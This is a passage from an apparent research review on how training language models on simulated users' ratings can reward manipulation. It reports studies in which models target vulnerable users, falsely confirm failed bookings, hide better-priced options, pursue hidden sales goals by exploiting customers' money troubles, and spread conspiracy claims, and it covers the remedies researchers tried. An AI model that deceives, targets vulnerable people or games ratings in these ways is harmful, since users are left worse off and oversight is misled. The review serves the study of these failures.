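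The false booking confirmation isn't a simulator exploit, because it would probably please real customers as much as simulated ones. Real customers can't see the booking system either, and they would find out that they had no table only when they got to the restaurant, which is after the point where the training conversation ends.

### Two users in a hundred

Most people wouldn't react well to a therapist who told them to keep gambling, so Williams and colleagues also trained the therapy model with a mixed population. The vulnerable users were described in their profiles as gullible or too dependent on the therapist, and they gave approving replies high ratings. The other users had independent personalities. Carroll (2024) explained in *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the project, that these users preferred compassionate replies that set boundaries.

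Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to identify them and encourage their harmful habits, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

A simple calculation shows why such a small minority can be enough. Suppose a harmful reply earns one point more than a good reply with a vulnerable user and one point less with anyone else. If the model can't tell users apart, harmful replies lose an average of 0.96 points. But suppose some detail is 100 times more common in the profiles of vulnerable users. Among users with that detail, the vulnerable share is

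$$\frac{0.02 \times 100}{0.02 \times 100 + 0.98} \approx 67\%$$

and a harmful reply now gains about 0.34 points on average. The highest-scoring policy is to manipulate these users and treat everyone else well.

The detail that distinguishes vulnerable users can be unrelated to gullibility. In one version, the only difference between the profiles was that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned the harmful behaviour even faster. In another, both types of user opened with the same message, so the model had to use the rest of the conversation to tell them apart. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others. Williams and colleagues expect these rates to depend on how common vulnerable users are.

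This is a problem for the idea that realism makes training safer. A developer who wants realistic simulated users will use persona conditioning to make them differ from one another. Some may then reward bad advice, and the model may use their descriptions to identify them. If all simulated users were equally sensible, training wouldn't teach the model to do this. Here 98% of users punished manipulation, as the honesty argument requires, but that didn't protect the other 2%.

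However, the experiment didn't compare a more lifelike population with a less lifelike one, and the researchers had written the vulnerability into the simulation. Williams and colleagues accept that their simulated ratings don't represent users in general. They argue that the result still matters if a small fraction of real users give ratings like these, which seems plausible.

They did not test the trained models on people, because that would have been expensive and possibly unethical. So it is unknown whether the models would recognise vulnerable people from their real messages, or whether the encouragement would change what those people do.

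### Remedies that moved the problem

Targeting also makes the behaviour hard to detect. After training in which 2% of users were vulnerable, the model scored the same as the original on standard tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users.

Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests, so a developer could easily have thought it had worked.

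Filtering the data helped more, but it failed in some settings. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this could stop the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking. In one of Carroll's examples, the user wants tickets for an international film festival, and the model remarks that watching subtitles for several films can be tiring. The filter often missed this behaviour, even though its instructions explained that users couldn't see booking errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

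The filter recognised most of the harmful conversations about therapy and politics, but the model still learned to produce harmful replies on those topics, apparently by extrapolating from the borderline examples that remained. Carroll compares the process to whack-a-mole, because each fix leaves the reward for manipulation in place.

Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten exchanges, but the harm was not significantly greater than with one or two. They attribute this result to their method, because training was unstable at that length, and they expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

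### Rating advice after the outcome

Liang and colleagues think immediate ratings cause trouble because they are partly predictions. A customer who has just chosen a television rates the advice by how good the television is likely to be, and the assistant can raise that expectation by lying. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, puts a simulated outcome in place of the prediction:

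1. A simulated customer asks the assistant about three products, then buys one of them or nothing.
2. A language model simulates what the customer would find out afterwards, such as whether the television has the necessary feature. This outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant claimed.
3. The simulated customer, who now knows the outcome, compares the conversation with one from another shop and chooses the better service.
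4. The training program makes the assistant's replies more like those in the preferred conversation.

They trained other assistants without the second step, so the customer judged the service right after the conversation. The two versions therefore differ in how realistic the consequences are, but the same model produces the simulated customer's wording and buying decisions in both. Unlike simulated users trained to resist manipulation, the customer doesn't need to spot a lie during the conversation.

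The shopping assistant has a list of each product's price and eight features, though the list sometimes leaves a feature unspecified. The customer can't see the features and has to ask. In one example, the customer needs a television that plays 3D films, and the three on offer cost $1,807, $1,475 and $953. The first two play 3D films, and the list doesn't specify whether the third does. An assistant trained on immediate judgements said all three could play them, so the customer bought the cheapest. The assistant trained with hindsight said that 3D capability was unspecified for the third, and the customer bought the one for $1,475.

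Liang and colleagues measure how much the customer really benefited as

$$U = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the customer buys nothing} \\ -1 & \text{if the product lacks the necessary feature} \\ \dfrac{\text{lowest price of a suitable product}}{\text{price paid}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the $953 television can't play 3D films, buying it scores −1, buying the $1,475 one scores 1, and buying the $1,807 one scores 1,475/1,807, or about 0.82.

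The next table shows results for assistants based on Llama-2-7B that talked with simulated customers. Satisfaction runs from −1 to 1. One training method used a fixed set of comparisons, and the other had the assistant keep trying new replies.

| Customer's judgement | Training method | Satisfaction | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Fixed comparisons | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Immediate | New replies | 0.97 | −0.71 |
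| After the outcome | Fixed comparisons | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| After the outcome | New replies | 0.41 | 0.18 |

When assistants were trained on immediate judgements, customers were almost perfectly satisfied but usually worse off than if they had bought nothing. The training method that could try new replies did more harm, as one would expect if the flaw lies in the reward and not in the method. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained assistants to recommend restaurants and online courses.

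*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, directly measured how often the shopping assistant lied about the cheapest product. When that product lacked the feature the customer wanted, the assistant claimed it had the feature in 11.8% of cases before training on immediate satisfaction and 67.9% afterwards. When the list didn't specify whether it had the feature, false assurances rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The researchers also estimated what the model treated as true, and concluded that training had made its claims depend much less on the facts without confusing it about what they were.

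### The shopping assistants and real people

Liang and colleagues then tested two assistants on 200 people. Each participant received a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, questioned one of the assistants, and decided what to buy. Participants rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could then return the product.

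| Measure | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret (choosing to return the product) | 64% | 23% |

The first row suggests that people couldn't tell which assistant was misleading them. A developer who collected ratings at the end of each conversation would have seen no reason to prefer the honest one.

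This study comes closer than any other to testing the two arguments on people, and it gives some support to both. The first column fits the transfer argument, because an assistant that had learned to mislead a simulated customer also led real people to buy the wrong products. The simulated customer was fairly realistic in this narrow setting. In a separate comparison, its buying decisions matched people's 95% of the time, and it preferred the same shop as most participants in all ten scenarios. The second column fits the honesty argument, because training with a simulated customer that could see the consequences produced an assistant that left real people better off.

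The two results together also match the second half of the espresso example, where a false deadline works on people until the simulation includes what happens afterwards. The first half remains untested because Liang and colleagues didn't train an assistant with a simulated customer whose buying decisions were less realistic. They also didn't test the original assistant on people, so we can't calculate how much of each effect transferred. The participants chose from a few set questions, read the assistants' prewritten replies, and spent none of their own money.

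The contrast with Williams and colleagues' results is weaker evidence about the effect of seeing consequences, because the two projects used different tasks and training methods. But the assistants that Liang and colleagues trained on immediate judgements behaved much like Williams and colleagues' booking assistant, and they differed from the honest assistants in the same study only in when the customer judged the service.

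Training with hindsight also seemed to make the assistant more truthful in general. On TrustLLM, a set of tests that the shopping training hadn't covered, average accuracy on questions about made-up information was 0.44 for the original model, 0.43 after training on immediate judgements and 0.50 after training with hindsight. But these tests don't reward deception, so they can't show how the model would behave if lying were rewarded.

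### Harm that nobody discovers

Hindsight works in the shop because a customer who needs 8K resolution will certainly find out whether the television has it. It would also expose the false booking confirmation for the same reason. But if the assistant talks someone out of going to a film festival, that person may never learn that the booking failed, and may not mind missing the festival.

Liang and colleagues report a failure of this kind. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the assistant's list included two suitable models, at $950 and $770. The assistant trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 model, so the customer bought it. The racks were adjustable, as the assistant had said, and the simulated outcome didn't show that the customer had paid $180 too much.

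As the false-deadline example showed, even a faithful simulation can favour lying if customers rarely find out. Real conversations suggest that harmful advice often goes unnoticed. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used language models to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. In about one conversation in 2,000, it found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, such as a conspiracy theory, with the assistant's support, and in some cases had acted on it. Most of these users went on believing it. Regret was common in a different group, who had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and then felt that the words weren't their own.

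A faithful simulation of the first group would reward the assistant for supporting the false belief, because the simulated user would never find out that it was false. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, Sharma and colleagues found that those with a moderate or severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions received a thumbs up more often than average. This is only a correlation, but it is what we would expect if immediate ratings often fail to reflect the harm.

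Liang and colleagues also tried giving the simulated customer complete information about the products. This again brought satisfaction into line with benefit, and in principle it would expose the overpriced dishwasher. It works by making the customer less realistic, since no real shopper has complete information. The same choice arises when users hold false beliefs, because the safest judge of the advice would be someone who knows the truth rather than a realistic copy of the user.

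For many kinds of advice, nobody has complete information. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to improve people's well-being, notes that such benefits arrive late and are hard to observe at scale. Developers therefore tend to reward what they can measure immediately, such as engagement or how helpful a reply seems.

### When the simulated outcome is wrong

A simulated outcome is a guess, but random errors needn't make the assistant dishonest. Suppose the simulation reports the wrong outcome 20% of the time, whatever the assistant said. If a good outcome scores 1 and a bad one −1, recommending a suitable product scores 0.6 on average, and lying about an unsuitable one scores −0.6. The errors shrink the difference, but honesty still scores higher on average, as it would at any error rate below 50%.

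Liang and colleagues also simulated outcomes with the assistant's own 7-billion-parameter model instead of a 70-billion-parameter one. The smaller model was less accurate, but customers' average benefit fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, compared with −0.71 for immediate judgements.

Systematic mistakes are more dangerous. For example, in the risky-choices setting of Williams and colleagues' experiment, the simulated users did experience a consequence. Those who took the harmful action, such as gambling for the first time, had a good experience, which could raise their later ratings. The model learned to leave out the risks so that more users would go ahead. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic, but a first evening at the casino is often enjoyable. A simulation that covered only that evening, and not the following year, would also teach a model to leave out the risks.

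Liang and colleagues derive how much a simulation can miss by stopping early. Suppose each step after the conversation counts $\gamma$ times as much as the step before. If the simulation covers $N$ steps, the part it leaves out can be at most

$$\gamma^{N+1}$$

of the largest possible difference between two outcomes. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a simulation of 30 steps misses at most 4%. With $\gamma = 0.99$, which might suit a debt or an addiction whose effects last for years, the same simulation can miss up to 73%. Simulating for longer reduces this number but leaves more room for errors in the simulation itself, as the section on the two arguments explained.

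### When the developer wants sales

Hindsight helps only if the developer rewards the assistant for what the customer thinks afterwards. Many companies would rather reward sales. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) found that training language models to win over simulated customers increased sales by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. The deception increased even though the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful.

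A refund policy could make deception much less profitable. At the regret rates in Liang and colleagues' human study, a shop that accepted returns would keep 77 of every 100 sales made by the assistant trained with hindsight, but only 36 of every 100 made by the misleading one. The misleading assistant would have to make more than twice as many sales to come out ahead, so a developer who counted only sales that weren't returned would have a commercial reason to train the honest one. That reason disappears if customers can't return what they bought or don't notice what is wrong with it.

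Businesses also often sell things using a model that another company trained. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a business gives an existing model a hidden sales goal in its instructions, without further training. For each of 540 everyday decisions, they found which of two options the model would normally recommend, then told it to promote the other.

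In one case, an airline customer who is short of money can take either a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a hidden goal, the model recommended the refund in all 20 attempts. When told to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's lack of money as the reason.

Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the hidden goal, and 12 of them used customers' distress or money problems to do so. Among the nine openly available models, the share of replies that promoted the business's option rose from 13.9% to 54.1%. These models used a customer's situation as leverage 10.4 percentage points more often when the customer was short of money than when money wasn't a problem, and 6.7 points more often when the customer was anxious than when the customer was calm. They did so slightly less often with customers who admitted knowing little about the subject than with those who knew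 a lot.

So a model can target vulnerable people without learning this from simulated users, although Jiang and colleagues measured only what the models wrote, not whether it influenced anyone. Honest training by the original developer may not prevent it. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) compared models before and after general training to follow instructions and satisfy users. Deception fell by up to 70% in a conversation about nutrition, where both sides had to cooperate. In a conversation about housing, where deceiving the other side helped the model succeed, deception rose by 32% for a smaller model and 235% for a larger one.

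The exception in Jiang and colleagues' study was GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, which promoted the hidden goal in at most 2.1% of replies under any of the instructions they tried. A model can therefore resist a business that wants it to mislead customers. Liang and colleagues' human study doesn't show whether an assistant trained with hindsight would do so, because neither of their assistants had instructions to sell a particular product.

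## What persuades real people: honest argument, false claims and manipulation

A simulated user that responded exactly as people do would reward a model for whatever influences people. What the model learned would depend on whether people respond mainly to good evidence or just as readily to invented evidence and appeals to fear and guilt. Several large experiments have measured this by having language models try to change people's minds.

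Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran the largest of these experiments, with 76,977 people in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Each participant rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the opinion again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Effects are in percentage points, usually compared with people who had no persuasive conversation.

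### Choosing replies with a model of human reactions

Hackenburg and colleagues also used people's reactions to make the models more persuasive:

1. They collected 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to persuade someone, and recorded how far each person's opinion moved.
2. They fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4o to predict that movement from the conversation so far. This is a reward model, a program that scores replies in place of a person.
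3. At each turn, the persuader wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the program sent the one with the highest predicted effect.
4. New people talked with the resulting persuader.

This raised the persuasive effect of two open Llama models by 2.32 points. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, went from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024.

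The reward model is in effect a simulated user that outputs only a change of opinion. It learned from human reactions, and the program chose replies that the model scored highly. Those replies also worked better on people who had contributed nothing to the model's training. Dezfouli and colleagues had shown the same effect with button presses, but this is the clearest demonstration in conversation.

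A short calculation shows why the gain should depend on how well the reward model tracks people. Suppose the real effects of the possible replies have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the predictions correlate with them at $\rho$. The highest of 12 normally distributed predictions is on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected gain from one choice is about

$$1.63\,\rho\,\sigma$$

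If the predictions are unrelated to what persuades people, $\rho$ and the gain are both zero. The gain also vanishes if all the possible replies are equally good. That may be why the same method added only about 0.6 points to models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which leaves less variation for the reward model to select from.

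Choosing among 12 replies is a much weaker form of optimisation than reinforcement learning. The program can send only replies the persuader happened to write, and these will rarely exploit flaws in the simulator, so more of the gain may carry over to people than it would after thousands of rounds of training. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't try a cruder reward model, so their experiment shows that optimising against a model of human reactions can work on people, but not how much the realism of that model matters.

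Human data doesn't always help. Fine-tuning the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations added only 0.26 points, which could be chance. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found nearly the opposite pattern with written arguments and 835 readers. Training their model to imitate arguments from an existing collection raised the average shift in opinion from 0.10 to 0.18 on their scale. Then training it to prefer arguments that had moved people more added nothing detectable. Both stages used the same collection, so there may have been little left to learn from it.

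### More claims, more persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models one of eight sets of instructions. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it only to be as persuasive as it could. Two techniques that campaigners regard well, appealing to the person's moral values and drawing out their views before arguing, did worse than the simple instruction. Adapting the argument to what the model knew about the person added less than half a point.

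Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. The reward model's choices added 1.15 claims per conversation, which at that rate would explain about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. The rate comes from comparing instructions and may not apply to the reward model, but the model was probably also selecting for something besides the number of claims.

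Experiments by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, point to quantity more directly. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared language models with increasingly skilled humans in 18,978 text conversations. The first three experiments were about political opinions:

| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans | AI's advantage |
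|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best of 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During the coaching, the debaters practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

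The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to a debater's length and speed, with messages of about 55 words sent after a wait of about 92 seconds. Normally it sent 294 words almost at once. The limits cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. People's ratings of its arguments, and of how much they had learned, fell by nearly twice as much as their ratings of how well it understood them. The limits changed length, speed and number of claims together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

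Election experiments are consistent with this. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), models argued for candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland. The models were mostly polite and offered evidence, and they shifted people's preferences more than video advertisements typically do.

These findings support the honesty argument, because if people respond to facts more than to psychological technique, a realistic simulated user would teach a model to give reasons. But manipulation, as defined earlier, depends on whether people can inspect those reasons. A 14-minute conversation with 37 claims contains one every 23 seconds, including the time people spend typing. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the long, fast messages may have given people less chance to evaluate the claims. They also can't tell whether people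 weighed each claim, came across the one argument that suited them, or took the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. In the last case, the AI would be exploiting a mental shortcut even if every claim were true.

### What false claims add

The 2025 project used a language model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and 81% of them were broadly accurate. But most of what made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate:

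| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on the share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model chooses the replies (Llama) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations (Llama) | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o replaces an older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Instructions to use fabricated information (Llama) | −0.7 (could be chance) | −2.5 |

The last row suggests that the falsehoods were a by-product of the effort to persuade rather than the reason it worked. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that conditions with more false claims were no more persuasive once they accounted for the total number of claims. David Rand, a co-author, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies aren't more compelling than truth.

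The fabrication test is weak, though, because the model already made many inaccurate claims and the instruction raised their share by only 2.5 points. Even a sizeable benefit from lying would have been hard to detect.

In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, so the result does not mean that people penalise lies either. This is a correlation, because nobody assigned true and false claims at random. If it holds, a simulated user that faithfully copied these people would reward false claims about as much as true ones. Training would then favour making more claims, even if the model had to invent some after running out of true ones.

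A similar pattern appears in the most persuasive conversations of the 2025 project. They contained 22.1 claims on average, compared with 5.6 in general, and 29.7% of those claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0%. They therefore contained roughly three times as many true claims and seven times as many false ones.

### When the facts are on the other side

Most political opinions have some good evidence behind them, so a persuader can be quite effective without lying. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, studied positions that mostly lack such evidence. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. In the experiments with GPT-4o, a fact-checking program rated about 91% of the theories false.

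The table shows how far the models moved people's belief on a 0-to-100 scale. The models had permission to lie in every version except the third.

| Model | False claims when arguing for the theory | Belief gained when arguing for it | Belief lost when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 26.5% | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 22.8% | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o with instructions to be accurate | 5.9% | 4.6 | 11.0 |
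| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Grok 4 | 82.1% | 20.9 | 18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.6% | 16.1 | 25.3 |

When GPT-4o was allowed to lie, it was about as good at spreading false beliefs as at correcting them. Arguing for the truth had an advantage only in producing large changes. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

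Instructing the model to be accurate is the closest anyone has come to running the test described earlier, removing a model's false claims and measuring how much of its influence remains. The instruction cut the model's success at promoting conspiracy theories by about two thirds but hardly affected its success at refuting them.

Some of that drop happened because the model stopped following its instructions. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to support the theory, it didn't, and it often argued against the theory once it started looking for accurate evidence. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of the standard model's effect, so the lies may have accounted for about a third of that effect.

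The rest came from statements that were mostly true. A model can manipulate someone without saying anything false, by mentioning suspicious facts and leaving out the innocent explanation. Developers who try to keep a sales model honest by penalising false promises, as Yang and colleagues do, would therefore miss some manipulation. The penalty would apply if the model said "only two left" when the warehouse was full, but not if it truthfully said a machine had excellent reviews and never mentioned that they were for last year's version.

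The political and conspiracy results are compatible if lies help mainly when the truth doesn't support the persuader's position, as when a shop has a poor product to sell. If so, a developer could reduce the incentive to lie by giving the model a better product to sell or letting it recommend something else, without changing how realistic the simulated customer is.

Gemini's share of false claims was more than twice Claude's, but Gemini gained less belief, so the share of false claims clearly isn't all that matters. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't show that lying makes a model less persuasive.

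A fourth recent model, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theories even when instructed to promote them, and lowered belief in them by 14 points. GPT-6.1 Sol similarly resisted hidden sales goals.

### Manipulative tactics

Lying is only one form of manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for eight others, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises, and false urgency. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the United States and India, in which Gemini 3 Pro argued for one side of a choice about public policy, investments or food supplements.

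One group of participants talked to a model with a hidden goal and explicit instructions to use manipulative tactics. A second group talked to a model with the same goal but instructions not to deceive people or invent misinformation. A third group read one-sided information cards instead.

In the policy conversations, the model used at least one of the eight tactics in 30.3% of its replies when it had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. Both versions influenced people more than the cards did on three of the four policy outcomes, but the two versions did not differ significantly from each other. The manipulative instructions did help with some outcomes in the other subjects, making people more confident in investment choices they already favoured and changing more people's minds about supplements.

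People were less likely to adopt the model's view in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in conversations where it made them doubt their surroundings or disparaged other groups. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting.

If the correlations reflect which tactics work, more realistic simulated users would reward a narrower range of manipulative tactics. A model might stop using guilt trips and learn to disparage the competition. An auditor counting manipulative messages would find fewer, but those that remained would be more effective.

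Akbulut and colleagues also generated conversations with simulated participants, and the model used manipulative tactics more often with them than with people, probably because of how simulated participants behave. A test that relies on simulated participants could therefore overstate how often a model will manipulate real users, which is a separate problem from misjudging whether the manipulation works.

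Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested decisions that look more like shopping. They asked 233 people to choose, for example, a fitness tracker to fit a budget. One option was suitable. The others were a product that probably didn't exist, one that cost too much, and one that was cheap at first but needed a subscription. Other participants chose how to handle emotional problems, such as criticism at work. Everyone talked to a version of GPT-4o before making a final choice:

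| Assistant | Switched to a harmful financial option | Switched to a harmful emotional option |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden goal and a list of psychological tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The paper's abstract gives 35.8% for the neutral assistant in the financial decisions, but the gap is large either way.

Giving the assistant a list of manipulation tactics made no difference. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden goal is enough, but the instructions for their assistant without the list also gave it points for steering people wrong and told it to consider the weaknesses in each person's personality, based on a questionnaire. Still, GPT-4o could evidently manipulate people without being taught how, so even a crude simulated user could reward tactics the model already had.

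### Whether people notice

The honesty argument relies on people noticing bad treatment, and in these experiments they mostly didn't. In the financial decisions, 87% of people described the assistant with a hidden goal as helpful, compared with 98% for the neutral one. Without being asked, 29% of people using the assistant with a list of tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% for the assistant with only a hidden goal. A simulated user that copied these people would slightly favour the subtler approach, and only if the model were penalised for raising suspicion.

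People were also bad at spotting false claims. In the experiments with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up. Their answers were almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate, with a correlation of 0.05. Participants also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

In the first conspiracy experiment, people rated the misleading model's arguments as stronger and more informative than those of the model that corrected them, and their trust in AI rose more. Costello and colleagues point out that these people already found their theory partly credible, so the misleading model was agreeing with them. Ratings at the end of the conversation would therefore have rewarded the misleading model, much as immediate ratings rewarded the misleading shopping assistants that Liang and colleagues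 trained.

People also resist persuasion when they distrust the speaker. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics, and persuaded them less when they saw it as politically biased. But it was arguing for what most economists believe, and was instructed not to deceive. Distrust of the speaker therefore made people resist accurate information. Because this kind of resistance doesn't distinguish honest arguments from deceptive ones, it does not reward a model for being honest.

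Telling people afterwards that they were misled, and correcting the false claims, is much more effective. After the conspiracy conversations, Costello and colleagues told participants that the model had misled them and used another conversation to correct its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. Real users seldom get such a correction, because someone has to know which claims were false and tell them straight away.

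### From opinions to actions

A sales model's reward depends on what people do, and the tactics that change behaviour may differ from those that change opinions. According to *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with a model raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. But a model or strategy's effect on opinions did not predict its effect on behaviour. When people learned more from a conversation, their opinions changed more, but they were no more likely to act.

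The most effective strategy for petitions combined everything the researchers had tried, including stirring emotions, getting people to agree to gradually larger requests, and making them anticipate regret. Some of these tactics can be legitimate, but others come close to pressure. The reassuring finding that evidence persuades best comes mostly from experiments on opinions, so it may not hold for a model rewarded for getting people to buy things.

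Information can still move people to act. In the last of the experiments with experts, an AI instructed to explain what a donation would achieve competed with professional canvassers to raise money for Save the Children. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7. Participants also felt that the AI, more than the canvassers, had pushed them towards gradually larger commitments, although this may just reflect a general sense of having been convinced.

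### How long the effects last

Most of the effect on opinions fades. In the 2025 project, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* reports that about a third remained after more than a month. The experiments with experts had the longest follow-up, at five to ten months. By then the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. When the Save the Children participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

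Because the effect of persuasion fades, people have some protection against a single conversation about politics, but less if they talk to the same model every day. Fading gives hardly any protection against a dishonest sale, because a false deadline only has to convince the customer until they pay. By the time the belief has faded, the shop may no longer accept returns.

### Outside the laboratory

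These experiments probably overstate how much a model could influence people in ordinary life. The participants were paid, and many conversations lasted around ten minutes or more. Few people would sit through that much political argument voluntarily, and those who did would also get information from friends and newspapers and hear the other side's arguments.

It's also unclear how chatbots compare with ordinary campaigning. Lin and colleagues compared the effects they found with the usual effects of video advertisements. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) tested the two directly on 5,267 people and three policy issues, and found that a chatbot based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. The model is now old, and results on a few policy issues may not apply to candidates, but the comparison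 suggests that reaching people could matter more than what the model says to them.

Laboratory experiments may understate the danger in one respect. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, but someone who asks a shopping assistant for advice may not expect this.

People may also be more careful when they have something to lose. In their last experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it. When the model argued against the theory, the share who would publicly support it fell by 24 percentage points. Arguing for the theory had much less effect. Even Claude and Grok, which had raised private belief the most, each added only about 9 points, which could be chance. One explanation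 is that people don't want to be caught spreading something false. A customer about to spend £300 might be similarly careful, but none of these experiments put more than a few pounds at stake.
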